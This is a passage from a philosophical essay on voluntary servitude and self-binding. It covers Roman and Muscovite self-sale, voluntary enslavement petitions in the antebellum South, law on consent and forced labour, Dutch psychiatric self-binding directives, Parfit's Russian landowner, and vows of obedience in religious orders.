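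In principle, Roman law held that a free person had no price and that a private agreement couldn't make anyone a slave. But the jurists worried about a swindle in which a free man had an accomplice sell him as a slave to an unsuspecting buyer, split the money with the accomplice, and then announced that he was free.

*The Digest or Pandects* (Scott, 1932) includes Roman rules against selling oneself into slavery. A person over twenty who let himself be sold and took part of the price couldn't later claim his freedom. A buyer who had known the man was free couldn't oppose his claim, but the man lost the right to claim his freedom if that buyer resold him to someone who didn't know. If a woman lost her freedom by letting herself be sold, any children she bore in slavery weren't free either. The emperor Hadrian allowed some people who had sold themselves to sue for their freedom if they returned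 their share of the money.

The law treated the sale as a fraud and punished the seller by enforcing it. Rio (2012), in *Self-sale and Voluntary Entry into Unfreedom, 300–1100*, thinks legislators left this loophole deliberately while denouncing the practice. Emperors canceled some private self-sales, but in her view they mainly wanted to control changes of status, which affected taxes. The only emperor who seriously tried to stop self-sale was Leo VI, in the late ninth century. He ordered both parties flogged and left the seller free.

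Nobody knows how many Romans sold themselves into slavery, and historians disagree about whether it was common. An early Christian letter mentions believers who did it to buy food for others. A character in Petronius's *Satyricon* did it to become a Roman citizen, since a master could make a slave a citizen by freeing him.

Early medieval documents show more bargaining. In model contracts from Angers, France, borrowers agree to do unfree work on certain days each week until they repay a loan, and one man pledges half of his free status. A miller gave himself to the abbey of Farfa in Italy but kept half the mill's revenue. At Lucca, a scribe mistakenly wrote that a man was giving himself as well as his property to a church, and had to issue a new charter. Rio concludes that many people treated freedom as something to bargain with, and that not all of them were destitute.

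*Ties of unfreedom in late antiquity and early Islam* gives a grimmer account, in which people saw self-sale as a last resort. Its evidence is that self-sale appears most often in descriptions of famines and disasters. Rio replies that chroniclers used such stories to condemn bad rulers. Both accounts may be right about different people, since someone with a skill or a field could negotiate with an abbey, but a starving family at a slave market probably couldn't negotiate.

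The sellers' children had less power to bargain because they were born unfree. This is a problem for libertarian defences of the contract, since Nozick's argument only allows a person to give up his own rights, not his children's.

### Muscovy

Self-sale was so common in Muscovy that the government had a Slavery Chancellery to register it. Hellie, in *Slaves*, suggests that slaves may have made up 10 percent of the population, and that about half of them were "limited service contract slaves". Until the 1590s, such a person borrowed money and worked for the lender for a year instead of paying interest. If he failed to repay the loan, he became a full slave, and his children inherited his status. After the 1590s, these slaves couldn't end their service by repaying the loan, but they went free when their owner died.

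The law code of 1649, the *Sobornoe Ulozhenie*, fixed the loan at 3 rubles a person and the minimum age at fifteen. It also valued the labour of a man working off a court judgment at 5 rubles a year. At that rate, a limited service slave could have worked off his loan in a little over seven months, yet he had to serve until his owner died. The 3 rubles can't have been the main reason people sold themselves. Hellie describes the arrangement as "a form of welfare", because the owner agreed to feed and clothe the slave.

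Some owners broke that agreement during famines by turning their slaves out to find their own food, while keeping the papers so they could reclaim the slaves later. The code let these slaves petition the Chancellery for their freedom. It gave less protection to people who had asked to become slaves and moved in without signing a contract. They could refuse to sign during the first three months, but after that officials issued the contract against their will.

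Russian peasants also sold themselves to avoid taxes, which slaves generally didn't pay, and this became more common after 1649. To recover the lost revenue, the government turned farming slaves into serfs in 1679 and household slaves in the early 1720s, which essentially abolished slavery in Russia. Doubts about consent seem to have had little to do with the decision.

Historians disagree about whether "slavery" is the right word. Stanziani, in *Slavery and Bondage*, notes that Hellie first translated the Russian term as "bondage" and then changed it to "slavery", to which Herbert Leventer objected. Unlike the carpenter's fourth contract, a limited service contract did end, but the servant had no say over when.

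### Choosing a master in the American South

In 1856, Virginia passed a law that let free Black men over twenty-one and women over eighteen petition to become the slaves of a master they chose. According to *Nominal slavery, free people of colour, and enslavement requests* (West, 2020), a court valued the petitioner, the master paid the court half that value and gave a bond for the rest, and from then on the petitioner had the same legal status as someone born a slave. Seven states had passed such laws by the Civil War, and South Carolina and Georgia allowed voluntary enslavement through special acts in individual cases.

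Arkansas went further and in 1859 barred free Black people from living in the state after 1 January 1860. They could leave or choose a master. If they did neither, the sheriff could arrest them and hire them out to the highest bidder. Historians estimate that about 700 free Black people lived there at the time, and most of them fled.

Very few people petitioned to be enslaved. West found 143 petitions across the South, and Ted Maris-Wolf found 110 petitioners in Virginia's county courts. About a quarter of a million free Black people lived in the South in 1860, so even if the two counts don't overlap, only about one in a thousand petitioned.

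Most of them wanted to stay with their families. Walker Fitch, a labourer of about twenty-one, petitioned Virginia's legislature in 1861 to become the slave of Michael Harman, who owned his wife and children. Fitch had already worked for Harman for several years. The petition describes Fitch as "weary of freedom", but it is in Harman's handwriting, and Harman stood to gain a young worker. West thinks Fitch may have agreed so that he could live with his family instead of visiting them.

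Robert Deam had even less choice. In 1860, an Arkansas sheriff caught him living in the state illegally, and he appeared in court and "selected" Thomas Yell as his master. Deam was fifty-five, and the court valued him at 250 dollars. He had lived with the Yells since at least 1850, and West thinks his wife and children may have been among Yell's slaves.

Some men entered bondage without going to court. A former slave from Tennessee remembered a free man named Wyatt who gave himself to the owner of a woman called Carrie so he could marry her. Mary Reynolds, another former slave, said her free father tried to buy her mother. The owner refused to sell, so her father married her mother and worked in the owner's fields like a slave.

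*To Live and Die in the Land of their Nativity*, an article from the research institute RIAS, describes other free Black people who petitioned to remain in their home states without giving up their freedom. These petitions are good evidence that people wanted to keep their homes and families, and that some accepted a master only because the law made it hard to do so while free.

### Reasonable choices and valid consent

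Fitch may well have chosen reasonably. He would have lived with his wife and children, done much the same work for the same man, and no longer had to fear expulsion. He also understood what he was agreeing to far better than Ruth does, because his family already lived in bondage. If anything was wrong with his consent, it was that he gave it under pressure.

A choice can be reasonable without being valid consent. How the options compare determines whether a choice is reasonable, but valid consent also depends on how the person came to have only those options. Someone facing an armed robber is wise to hand over her purse, but the robber doesn't become its owner. Yet having only one tolerable option doesn't always invalidate consent. A woman with a burst appendix has no good alternative to surgery, but she can still validly consent to it, because the surgeon didn't cause her illness and asks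 only for permission to treat it.

The legislators of Arkansas were in the robber's position, because they created the threat that made slavery look acceptable. It is harder to say this of a master like Harman, who hadn't written Virginia's laws and might have said he was only offering Fitch a way to stay. But he owned Fitch's family, and he could have let Fitch live with them without owning him too. He used one wrong, the family's enslavement, to get Fitch's permission for another. Carrie's owner did the same, though the story about Wyatt mentions no expulsion law.

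Poverty makes the question harder. If need alone invalidated consent, poor people couldn't validly accept a job or a loan, which would leave them worse off. Someone who buys a starving man may not have caused the famine, and in that respect he resembles the surgeon, but he asks for much more than he needs to help. The Frankish king Charles the Bald urged people who could afford it to buy the starving as an act of charity, but he also set terms on which those sold could buy back their freedom. If they have that right, the buyer recovers what he spent on the rescue, but otherwise he gets a lifetime of labour for some food, which looks like the unfair bargaining advantage that can make consent invalid.

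If the legislature had rejected Fitch's petition because his consent was invalid, and changed nothing else, he would still have lived apart from his family and might have had to leave the state. He needed the legislature to stop threatening him, and he needed Harman to free his family. Calling his consent invalid criticizes the legislature and Harman, and doesn't imply that Fitch was foolish or incapable of deciding.

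We know a fair amount about who accepted such terms. Many were hungry or in debt, some were avoiding taxes, and in the American South most wanted to stay with their families. We know less about what they thought, because masters and scribes wrote most of the documents.

It also can't show that nobody could choose bondage freely. A secure person who simply wanted to serve might have had no reason to go to court, or made an informal arrangement that left no record. The closest case in Rio's study is a wealthy widow and her daughter, who gave themselves and a good deal of property to Farfa. But the document doesn't mention any service, and Rio doubts that their lives changed much.

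### How the law came to disregard consent

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution (1865) abolished slavery and "involuntary servitude", except as punishment for a crime. Nobody could lawfully own a slave, so a petition like Fitch's could no longer succeed. But the word "involuntary" left it unclear whether lesser kinds of servitude became involuntary when someone who had agreed to serve later wanted to leave.

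Four sailors signed on to a merchant ship and then deserted in Oregon, and the authorities arrested them and put them back on board. In *Robertson v. Baldwin* (1897), the Supreme Court upheld this, partly because it feared that otherwise no soldier or sailor could bind himself to serve for even a day, and partly because the law had long treated sailors as an exception.

The Peonage Act of 1867, which Congress passed largely because of debt bondage in New Mexico, abolished the "voluntary or involuntary" service of peons, people whose creditors forced them to work off a debt. The word "voluntary" covers debtors who agreed to the arrangement. The Supreme Court explained in *Clyatt v. United States* (1905) that a debtor may still pay with his labour as long as he can quit at any time. If he quits, he owes damages for breaking the contract, but nobody can force him to continue.

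*Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) concerned a less direct form of compulsion. Alonzo Bailey, a Black farm worker, agreed to work for a company for a year at 12 dollars a month. He took an advance of 15 dollars, which the company would deduct from his wages, and left after a little over a month. Alabama made it a crime to take such an advance with intent to defraud, and let juries presume that intent if a worker left without repaying. Its rules of evidence also kept Bailey from testifying about his intent. The trial court fined him 30 dollars and costs, with 136 days of hard labour if he didn't pay.

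The Supreme Court reversed Bailey's conviction. It held that Alabama was using the criminal law to force people to work off their debts, which violated the Thirteenth Amendment and the Peonage Act. Bailey's agreement to do the work made no difference. This resembles Mill's position on the slavery contract, because the company could still sue Bailey for the money but the state couldn't force him to keep working.

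Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented, arguing that if the labour contract was lawful, the state could punish people for breaking it, since punishment only gave them a stronger motive to do what they had promised. But a worker with no money can avoid hard labour only by staying in the job, whereas a debt leaves him free to go. Alabama's method also resembled the Roman one, because in both places the authorities could use an accusation of fraud to enforce a bargain that they couldn't enforce openly.

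International law also came to define slavery without reference to consent. The Slavery Convention of 1926 defines it as the condition of a person over whom someone exercises any or all of the powers of ownership. A supplementary convention of 1956 covers debtors who pledge their own labour, if its value doesn't go towards paying off the debt. It would have covered the Muscovite contracts, because the slave's work never reduced what he owed.

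Forced labour is different because its usual legal definition requires that the person didn't volunteer for the work, so a court has to consider consent. The European Court of Human Rights' *Chowdury and Others v. Greece* (2017) concerned 42 Bangladeshi men without work permits, recruited to pick strawberries for 22 euros a day. According to the AIRE Centre's *Joint statement on Chowdury and others v Greece* (2017), they worked twelve-hour days under armed guard and weren't paid. When about 150 workers demanded their wages in April 2013, someone shot at them and severely injured 30.

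*In depth analysis of the case ECHR Chowdury*, from the United Nations crime office (UNODC), lists the evidence that the workers had been free. They could go shopping and play cricket, had gone on strike three times, and had accepted the terms of employment at the start. A Greek court acquitted the defendants of trafficking. The European Court nevertheless held that this was forced labour and trafficking, and that Greece had failed to protect the workers and investigate properly. It said that a worker's prior consent isn't enough to rule out forced labour. When an employer abuses his power or takes advantage of his workers' vulnerability to exploit them, they aren't offering their work voluntarily.

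The men may have consented validly when they took the job, since they expected to be paid. But as the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Chowdury and others v. Greece* explains, they feared that if they left, they would never receive their back pay and might be put in immigration detention. Each week the employer withheld their wages, they had more to lose by leaving.

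## Psychiatric patients who bind their future selves

A court that refuses to send a runaway servant back sides with the person who has changed his mind. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus asks his crew to hold him to his earlier decision instead. The goddess Circe has warned him that the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear the song and live, so he blocks the rowers' ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be untied. He does beg when the ship passes the Sirens, and they leave him tied.

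Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew of Ulysses (the Latin name for Odysseus) know which of his orders to follow. A captain's latest order usually cancels his earlier ones, but the crew have reason to make an exception here because he predicted the later order while he was calm and told them not to follow it.

Odysseus is competent when he asks to be tied up before the ship reaches the Sirens. During the song, he wants to be freed. Once the ship is out of earshot, he can think about both decisions and say whether the crew did right. The paper Ruth signs provides for the day she signs it and the day she objects, but her arrangement has no planned end, so she may never get her life back and be able to judge how it went.

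### From a signature to a hospital bed

Since the 1970s, supporters have promoted a similar arrangement in psychiatry, called a self-binding directive or Ulysses contract. A patient who is well consents to compulsory treatment in a future crisis and tells clinicians to overrule her if she refuses it then. People with bipolar disorder are obvious candidates, because severe episodes of mania or depression often take away their competence to decide about treatment, and recovery restores it.

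Suppose Clara, a teacher in Utrecht, has had three manic episodes. Each time, she stopped taking her medication, gave away her savings and insisted that she had never felt better. She has now been well for a year and wants to avoid a fourth episode.

Clara drafts a directive with the clinician responsible for her care. GGZ Oost Brabant, a Dutch mental health provider, tells patients that they must be at least sixteen and that an independent expert must establish that they understand the document and its consequences. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025) reports that Dutch law also requires the directive to specify when it should take effect, what care she wants, how long compulsory treatment may last, how long the document stays valid, and whom to contact. She writes that if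 she sleeps less than three hours a night for four nights and stops taking her tablets, she wants immediate admission, a particular drug, and at most six weeks of compulsory care.

Eight months later, Clara's sister notices the signs and calls the clinic. Clara says she is fine and the directive was a mistake. But *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a patient can't revoke this kind of directive in the circumstances for which she wrote it. Before her clinicians can act on the directive, a second, independent psychiatrist must review the case and a judge must authorise treatment.

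If the judge agrees, the hospital treats Clara against her will. After she recovers, she and her clinicians should review what happened and revise the directive. In *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023), one patient said that every episode had taught her more about which medicines to ask for and which to rule out.

### What patients think of the idea

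The largest body of evidence on patients' views comes from a British survey. In autumn 2017, the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list, and 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder completed it. Asked whether it was a good idea for a person's advance care plan to count "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness", 77 percent said definitely or probably yes, 13 percent were neutral, and 10 percent said no.

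Respondents then gave their reasons. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed 565 usable answers, of which 463 were in favour, 65 against and 37 undecided. Of those in favour, 89 percent said that their thinking, or people's thinking generally, becomes distorted during an episode. Some described turning into someone else. One respondent, who already gave staff permission to detain them if necessary, wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Only 13 percent of those in favour mentioned practical benefits of any kind, and eight people mentioned suicide, although advocates usually justify directives as a way to reduce risk.

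About half of the opponents had practical worries, such as that a plan might be out of date by the time anyone used it. One feared being committed "forever" to a document that a controlling family might exploit. Two objections were more fundamental. Twenty-six of the 65 opponents said that a person's thinking during an episode can still be valid, and 26 said that overruling it violates her rights or dignity. One respondent said that manic periods were happy and productive, and expected psychiatrists to push for treatment anyway. Better drafting won't satisfy that person, who even while well disagrees with the psychiatrists about whether mania is bad.

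We shouldn't read the 77 percent as the share of all patients who support directives. Only 5.61 percent of the mailing list completed the survey, counting carers who filled in a parallel version. The people who gave reasons were mostly white British women, and about two thirds had a degree or diploma. The question also began by saying that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged them to agree. People can also approve of the idea without wanting to use it themselves. Van Melle and colleagues report that 69 percent of the 932 favoured a self-binding clause in their own directive.

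Still, among those who gave reasons, 36 percent of supporters had been involuntarily detained, compared with 25 percent of opponents. *Why have I not been told about this?*, which covers the whole survey, found that people were more likely to be interested in self-binding if they had experienced compulsory treatment or if they trusted mental health services. The link with trust makes sense, since a patient who distrusts her psychiatrist has good reason not to give him more power over her.

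The United Nations committee on disability rights rejects the idea of impaired capacity and wants to abolish involuntary treatment, although it supports advance planning. On that view, Clara may write her plan, but nobody may enforce it once she objects, which would remove the part most respondents wanted. Gergel and colleagues think the survey counts against the committee's position. The survey does show that many patients don't regard all compulsion as an insult, but it doesn't refute the minority. Patients in the minority can protect themselves by not signing, but only as long as hospitals and families don't press them to sign.

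### The Dutch law in practice

The Netherlands has had a law on self-binding directives since 2008. The current rules are in the Dutch government's *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), or Compulsory Mental Healthcare Act, which took effect on 1 January 2020 and allows compulsory care only as a last resort. Nauta and Meynen (2025), in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*, explain that a judge must normally find that a mental disorder is causing a risk of harm, and that compulsion is necessary, likely to work and proportionate. Under the act, one purpose of such care is to restore the patient's mental health so that she regains as much autonomy as possible.

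Clara's directive is useful because it lets clinicians act before she becomes dangerous. In interviews by van Melle and colleagues, one patient reported never reaching the level of danger that the ordinary rules require, so the hospital couldn't have admitted them in time without a directive. A psychologist described a patient whose stay could double in length if medication started late. Another patient used a directive to avoid an institution where they knew too many people.

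But few people have directives, and clinicians don't always manage to follow them. In one case everyone, including the court, agreed that a patient needed treatment at once, but the authorisation didn't arrive within the three days it should have taken. In another, a woman had used her directive to request medication on admission, but the outpatient team didn't tell the ward about it for a week. The people in these interviews complained more often that a directive hadn't worked when they needed it than that it had bound the patient too tightly, which is what philosophers mostly worry about.

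Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients, thirteen professionals and a policy expert, and found that the interviewees rarely raised the fundamental objections in the ethical literature, such as that a patient may genuinely change their mind. The researchers' suggestion that these objections don't apply in practice goes too far, because all the patients had directives and most of the professionals had helped write or approve them. The researchers acknowledge that people who had decided against directives might have answered differently.

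Nauta and Meynen report that the act has created a lot of paperwork and hasn't yet reduced coercion, one of its main aims. After its first official evaluation, the Dutch government drafted amendments to strengthen patients' legal position and make the rules easier to carry out. There is little evidence yet on whether directives themselves prevent harm. *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the arguments in 50 articles. King's College London's *A systematic review of the reasons behind self-binding directives* recommends pilot projects with competence checks and independent review as the next step.

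### The Russian landowner

When Clara objects, she can say that she no longer wants this and that people are entitled to change their minds. Anyone who thinks she should be ignored has to explain why her earlier wishes have more authority than her present ones.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) that what matters in a person's identity over time is a set of psychological connections, such as memory, intention and character, and that these connections come in degrees. When someone changes greatly, we may describe their life as a series of selves, much as historians divide a nation's history into periods.

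Parfit's example is a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks for her consent to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel bound to the young man she married, and believe that her husband can't release her from a promise she made to someone else.

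Parfit contrasts the landowner with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, however much he begs. The friend can refuse him without supposing that he has become a new person, because addiction clouds his judgement. Parfit says the same of Odysseus. But most of us believe that a person with clear judgement can always release someone from a promise made to him. The landowner's judgement is clear, so Parfit needs successive selves to explain how the wife could still be bound by her promise.

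Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the explanation undermines itself. If the landowner is a new self, the young man was giving away somebody else's inheritance. Parfit also accepts that a promise might not bind the later selves of the person who makes it, and the wife has changed over twenty years too, so perhaps her promise no longer binds her. And if her husband's change of politics is like a death, she is now his widow, whereas the document requires the consent of his wife. Beck adds that a man who loses his socialism keeps many of his memories, traits and projects, so he should keep some right to release her from her promise.

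The point about the inheritance seems the most damaging. The young man has to be the same person as the heir to sign the land away, but a different person to stop the heir from taking it back. Parfit suggests that later selves might inherit commitments, as children perhaps inherit their parents'. But if the landowner can inherit his younger self's commitments, he can presumably also inherit the right to release his wife from her promise.

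Other critics argue, on Kantian grounds, that even if Parfit is right about the metaphysics, we have practical reasons to set his theory aside when we deliberate. Anomaly (2008) describes these replies in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason* and thinks they fail as a general answer to Parfit, but they fit Clara's case rather well. When she plans her treatment, she has to think of the woman in the hospital bed as herself, or she would have no right to consent on that woman's behalf.

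For the same reason, patients who say they become a different person during an episode give a poor argument for directives if they mean it literally. Clara would then be authorising doctors to medicate a stranger. A better argument is that she is the same person throughout but can't weigh the decision while manic. This makes her case like those of the smoker and Odysseus. The landowner's case is different, and it doesn't support holding someone to a choice he has rejected with a clear mind.

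### When the person refusing is still competent

This defence works only if Clara has lost her competence by the time the judge overrules her. But a directive does the most good early in an episode, before she has given away her savings, when she may still be competent. One of the Dutch patients had written that a bit of excitement was acceptable, and admitted that it was hard to tell when it became hypomania, a milder form of mania.

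Gergel and colleagues describe several proposals for dealing with this. Clinicians could apply the directive whether or not the patient is competent, give her long-term values priority over the ones she holds when ill, act on the level of risk, or treat competence as a matter of degree. Most of the survey's respondents, though, seemed to assume that clinicians would use a directive only after the person had lost the ability to decide. Only twelve worried that this might be hard to ensure. The researchers find that reassuring, but it shows only what patients expect, not that a psychiatrist can recognise when a patient has lost that ability.

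One argument for letting Clara choose the early trigger anyway is that she knows how quickly she gets worse. If the trigger is wrong, she loses a few weeks, but if she waits, she might lose a job or her life. But if she is still competent when she refuses, doctors can't justify the treatment by saying that she can't judge. They would be holding her by force because of an earlier decision that she now competently rejects, much as others would hold Ruth under her last clause. The safer rule is to let the early signs trigger an assessment and an offer of treatment, and to allow compulsion only if the assessment finds that she can't decide.

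Another reason for caution is that the law doesn't treat all earlier choices equally. Gloeckler and colleagues found that in Germany, an advance refusal of psychiatric treatment is as binding as an advance refusal of any other treatment. Dutch clinicians may override such a refusal if the patient meets the criteria for compulsory care. So Clara can bind herself to accept treatment but can't reliably bind her doctors to withhold it. If respect for her competent choice were the only reason to honour directives, both choices should count. Dutch law evidently also favours treatment, which is defensible, but it means that enforcing a directive isn't always purely a matter of respecting autonomy.

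### "The patient thanked us"

Suppose Clara recovers after five weeks and thanks the staff. Several respondents to the British survey reacted this way to their own episodes. One supported self-binding when looking back on their last detention, although they had thought very differently at the time. Another often came out of episodes grateful not to have died by suicide. Gergel and colleagues also mention a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later thought their involuntary treatment was justified.

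Clara's approval deserves weight because she is competent again and knows more about compulsory treatment than she did when she signed. But it comes too late to authorise the treatment, since on the night of her admission the doctors can only predict that she will approve. If that prediction were enough, they wouldn't need her directive, and could forcibly treat anyone who seemed likely to be grateful afterwards. Her later approval can confirm that they understood her consent correctly, but it can't replace that consent.

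Grateful patients are also easy to overcount, because doctors hear more from those who recovered and stayed in touch than from those who left angry or never got better. A patient may say thank you because she needs her psychiatrist's goodwill. Others may be glad to be alive and still think the staff treated them badly.

Another problem is that the change itself can produce the approval, as it might for someone who joins a group mind. In Clara's case, the treatment can't have created her wish for it, because she wanted it before the episode as well as after. An influence already present when she signed, such as a dominating relative, could still have done so. But if she comes to regret what happened, she can decline to make another directive. Her approval after one episode is therefore most useful as evidence of what she would want in the next.

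### Savers and constitutions

Many healthy people bind themselves too. The political theorist Jon Elster surveys the methods in *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of his book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). People who want to protect themselves against passion or a change of preference can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid learning about it. Economists call these commitment devices.

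In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) surveyed 1,777 current and former clients of a bank in the Philippines, then offered a randomly chosen 710 of them an account that restricted access to their own savings. Of these, 202 (28.4 percent) opened one. After a year, average balances had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in the control group. Some people evidently want to restrict themselves, and it can help them, though most people offered the account turned it down.

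A later Philippine experiment gives more reason to worry. The bank offered one group an account with regular instalments and let savers set their own penalty for missing payments. It offered another group an account with limits on withdrawals. Innovations for Poverty Action puts take-up at 27 percent for the instalment account and 42 percent for the account with limits. The research paper, *When Commitment Fails*, reports that the instalment offer had a large effect on average bank savings, but that 55 percent of those who took it up defaulted. They may have chosen penalties too small to keep them saving. People can know that they have a problem with self-control and still misjudge how much binding they need. These savers lost some money and could choose differently next time, whereas Ruth would have to live with her mistake.

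Many writers have extended the idea from individuals to societies, treating a constitution as a people's way of protecting itself against its own unwise decisions. The book's chapter on constitutions, *Ulysses Unbound*, quotes an early version from Spinoza, who pointed out that even Persian kings, whom their subjects worshipped as gods, couldn't repeal established laws.

Elster (2000) came to doubt the comparison, and in the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* he credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who told him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than the view that constitutions are essentially self-binding. He points out that Odysseus, besides having himself tied to the mast, put wax in the rowers' ears. A majority that adopts a constitution likewise restricts the minority that voted against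 it and later generations that never voted on it.

Elster's doubt applies in psychiatry too, because other people may have their own reasons for wanting Clara in hospital. Her sister may be tired, and her psychiatrist may want an easier patient. If they wrote most of the directive, they would be binding her and calling it self-binding. A psychologist in the Dutch interviews described a patient with an intellectual disability whose partner did not have one. The psychologist thought the partner and the professionals should each watch the other's influence on what the patient signed.

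### What Clara keeps

Clara's directive is much easier to defend than Ruth's paper, partly because it covers so little. Clara gives up one kind of decision, in a condition she has already been through three times, so she has a fair idea of what she is consenting to, while Ruth can't foresee most of what she is agreeing to.

The time limits deal with much of Mill's worry about evidence. Clara's presence in a locked ward doesn't show that she wants to be there, but within weeks she will be able to say what she thinks of it, and the directive expires if she doesn't renew it.

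The judge and the second psychiatrist also protect her, because neither of them drafted the directive and both can check whether the signs she described have appeared and whether she can still decide for herself. Ruth has no independent person to make such checks.

The treatment also aims to restore Clara's ability to refuse it, whereas the Parkinson's patient who chose stimulation accepted impaired judgement in order to be able to move. If Clara's treatment works, there is no longer a reason to overrule her. A master has no comparable reason to let a servant go, and the assistant could make excellent decisions for thirty years without Ruth getting any better at making her own.

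Ruth could adopt a version of Clara's directive if she had, say, a history of gambling away her wages during manic episodes. She could let the assistant block large payments for six weeks when a psychiatrist confirmed that an episode had begun, give a judge the power to end the block, and decide each year whether to renew the arrangement. She would give up far less than she asked to, and she would still choose her own career.

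## The vow of obedience in religious orders

Clara gives up one decision for a few weeks, whereas monks, nuns and friars in Catholic religious orders promise to obey a superior for life. They also give up marriage and usually most control over property. The superior can decide where they live and what work they do. Few lasting institutions come as close to what Ruth wants, and monks and nuns have had about fifteen hundred years to learn what goes wrong in them.

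### How a monk makes the promise

Benedict of Nursia wrote his Rule for monks in Italy in about 530, and Benedictine monasteries still follow it. Chapter 58, translated in Saint Meinrad Archabbey's *The Instruction for Receiving Brothers*, makes it hard to join. A man who wants to enter has to keep knocking for four or five days and put up with bad treatment. After a few days in the guest quarters he joins the novices, the monks in training, and an experienced monk watches over him. The monks warn him about all the hardships ahead. After two months they read him the whole Rule and tell him that he may enter if he can keep it and is free to go if he can't. They read it to him again six months later, and a third time four months after that.

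If the novice still wants to stay, he promises obedience, a monastic way of life, and stability, which means remaining in the community. He writes out the promise himself, or at least puts his mark on it, and lays it on the altar. He gives everything he owns to the poor or to the monastery. From that day the Rule forbids him to leave, and he no longer has power even over his own body. But the monks keep his old clothes so that they can take back the monastery's if he ever leaves.

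Ruth also took a year to decide, but she spent it thinking about her arrangement, while the novice spends his living under a superior. He therefore knows far more about what he is agreeing to, though he still can't know what the next abbot will be like.

The Catholic Church now spreads the decision over several years. Suppose a man named Martin enters a monastery at twenty-three. Under the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, his admission is invalid if force or grave fear made him enter. He spends at least twelve months as a novice and can leave whenever he likes. He then takes temporary vows for three to six years, and when they expire he can leave or ask to take perpetual vows. He will be about twenty-seven before he can promise anything for life. Until then he has repeated chances to leave, so his staying is the kind of evidence Mill wanted, though it becomes weaker evidence once he has taken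 perpetual vows.

### Obeying like a corpse

Benedict wanted monks to obey without delay, as if the order came from God. He required the abbot to consult the whole community on important matters but left the decision to him (*The Rule of St. Benedict*, Medieval Sourcebook). Under chapter 68 of the Rule, a monk given a task beyond his strength may patiently explain why he can't do it (*If Things Impossible Are Assigned to a Brother*, Saint Meinrad Archabbey). If the abbot insists, the monk should trust in God and obey.

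Ignatius of Loyola, who founded the Jesuits in the sixteenth century, asked for more than outward obedience. Part VI of the Jesuit *Constitutions* tells a Jesuit to let his superior direct him "as if he were a lifeless body" or an old man's staff. He should carry out each command, want what his superior wants, and judge that the command is good.

Ignatius ranked these as three degrees in *On Perfect Obedience*, a letter of 1553. He thought the lowest, merely doing what one is told, doesn't deserve to be called obedience, and the highest is submitting one's judgement. He admitted that people can't believe whatever they choose, because the mind naturally assents to what seems true. But he thought the will can incline the mind towards the superior's opinion where the evidence is inconclusive. One of his models was Abbot John, who watered a dry stick for a year because his superior had told him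 to. Ignatius thought even an imprudent superior deserves obedience, because he holds God's place.

Ignatius wrote the letter partly to restore discipline. Jesuits in Portugal had split into factions around a popular and easy-going superior, Simão Rodrigues. Ignatius had replaced him and told the new superior to dismiss anyone who disobeyed. The letter may therefore be a poor guide to how ordinary Jesuits lived. Ignatius also allows objections in it. A Jesuit who disagrees should pray, put his difficulty to the superior, and then regard whatever the superior decides as better.

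### Orders a monk may refuse

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argued, in New Advent's *Question 104. Obedience*, that people needn't obey their superiors in everything, for two reasons. A higher authority may have commanded the opposite, as when an emperor overrules a governor or God overrules both, or the order may concern something outside the superior's authority. A soldier must obey his general about the war, but servants needn't obey their masters about whether to marry. Aquinas quoted the Roman philosopher Seneca, who held that slavery doesn't extend to the whole man, because his mind remains his own.

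Aquinas held that members of religious orders owe obedience only in what belongs to their order's way of life, and that obeying in other lawful matters is an extra perfection. He called it "indiscreet" to obey an unlawful order. Martin's abbot can move him from the school to the laundry, but Martin must refuse an order to falsify the accounts.

Aquinas also held that nobody owes another human being obedience in the inner movements of the will, which is where Ignatius most wanted it. Both could be right if Aquinas meant only that this obedience is not owed, and Ignatius was asking for it as a gift. Ignatius does tell his readers to offer their liberty freely, but he also calls obedience of the understanding necessary for anyone in religious life, which is harder to reconcile with Aquinas.

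Ignatius made an exception for orders that are manifestly sinful. But a Jesuit needs his own judgement to recognise one, and Ignatius tells him to look for reasons in favour of every command and to presume that it comes from God. After twenty years of this, he would still see that an order to kill someone was wrong, but he might not see anything wrong with an order to move money quietly between accounts.

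*The Jesuits and the Church in History* points out that Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, spoke of the "obedience of corpses", a phrase that closely parallels the Jesuit text. The comparison leaves out the exception for sin, which would have required a Jesuit in Eichmann's position to refuse. But Alfred Delp, a German Jesuit whom the Nazis executed in 1945, also saw a danger within the Church, and he addressed his criticism of obedience to his own order first.

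Jesuits now have a procedure for these conflicts, set out in *Part VI* of the Complementary Norms, a modern supplement to their Constitutions. A man whose conscience forbids him to obey a command should explain his reasons to his superior. He can appeal to a higher superior, and if both sides agree, they can seek advice from others, including people outside the order. If he still can't obey, the superior decides what to do, considering the good of the order and the man's conscience. A man who repeatedly faces such conflicts should consider another way of life, so he may lose his home and his work by following his conscience.

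### Leaving after perpetual vows

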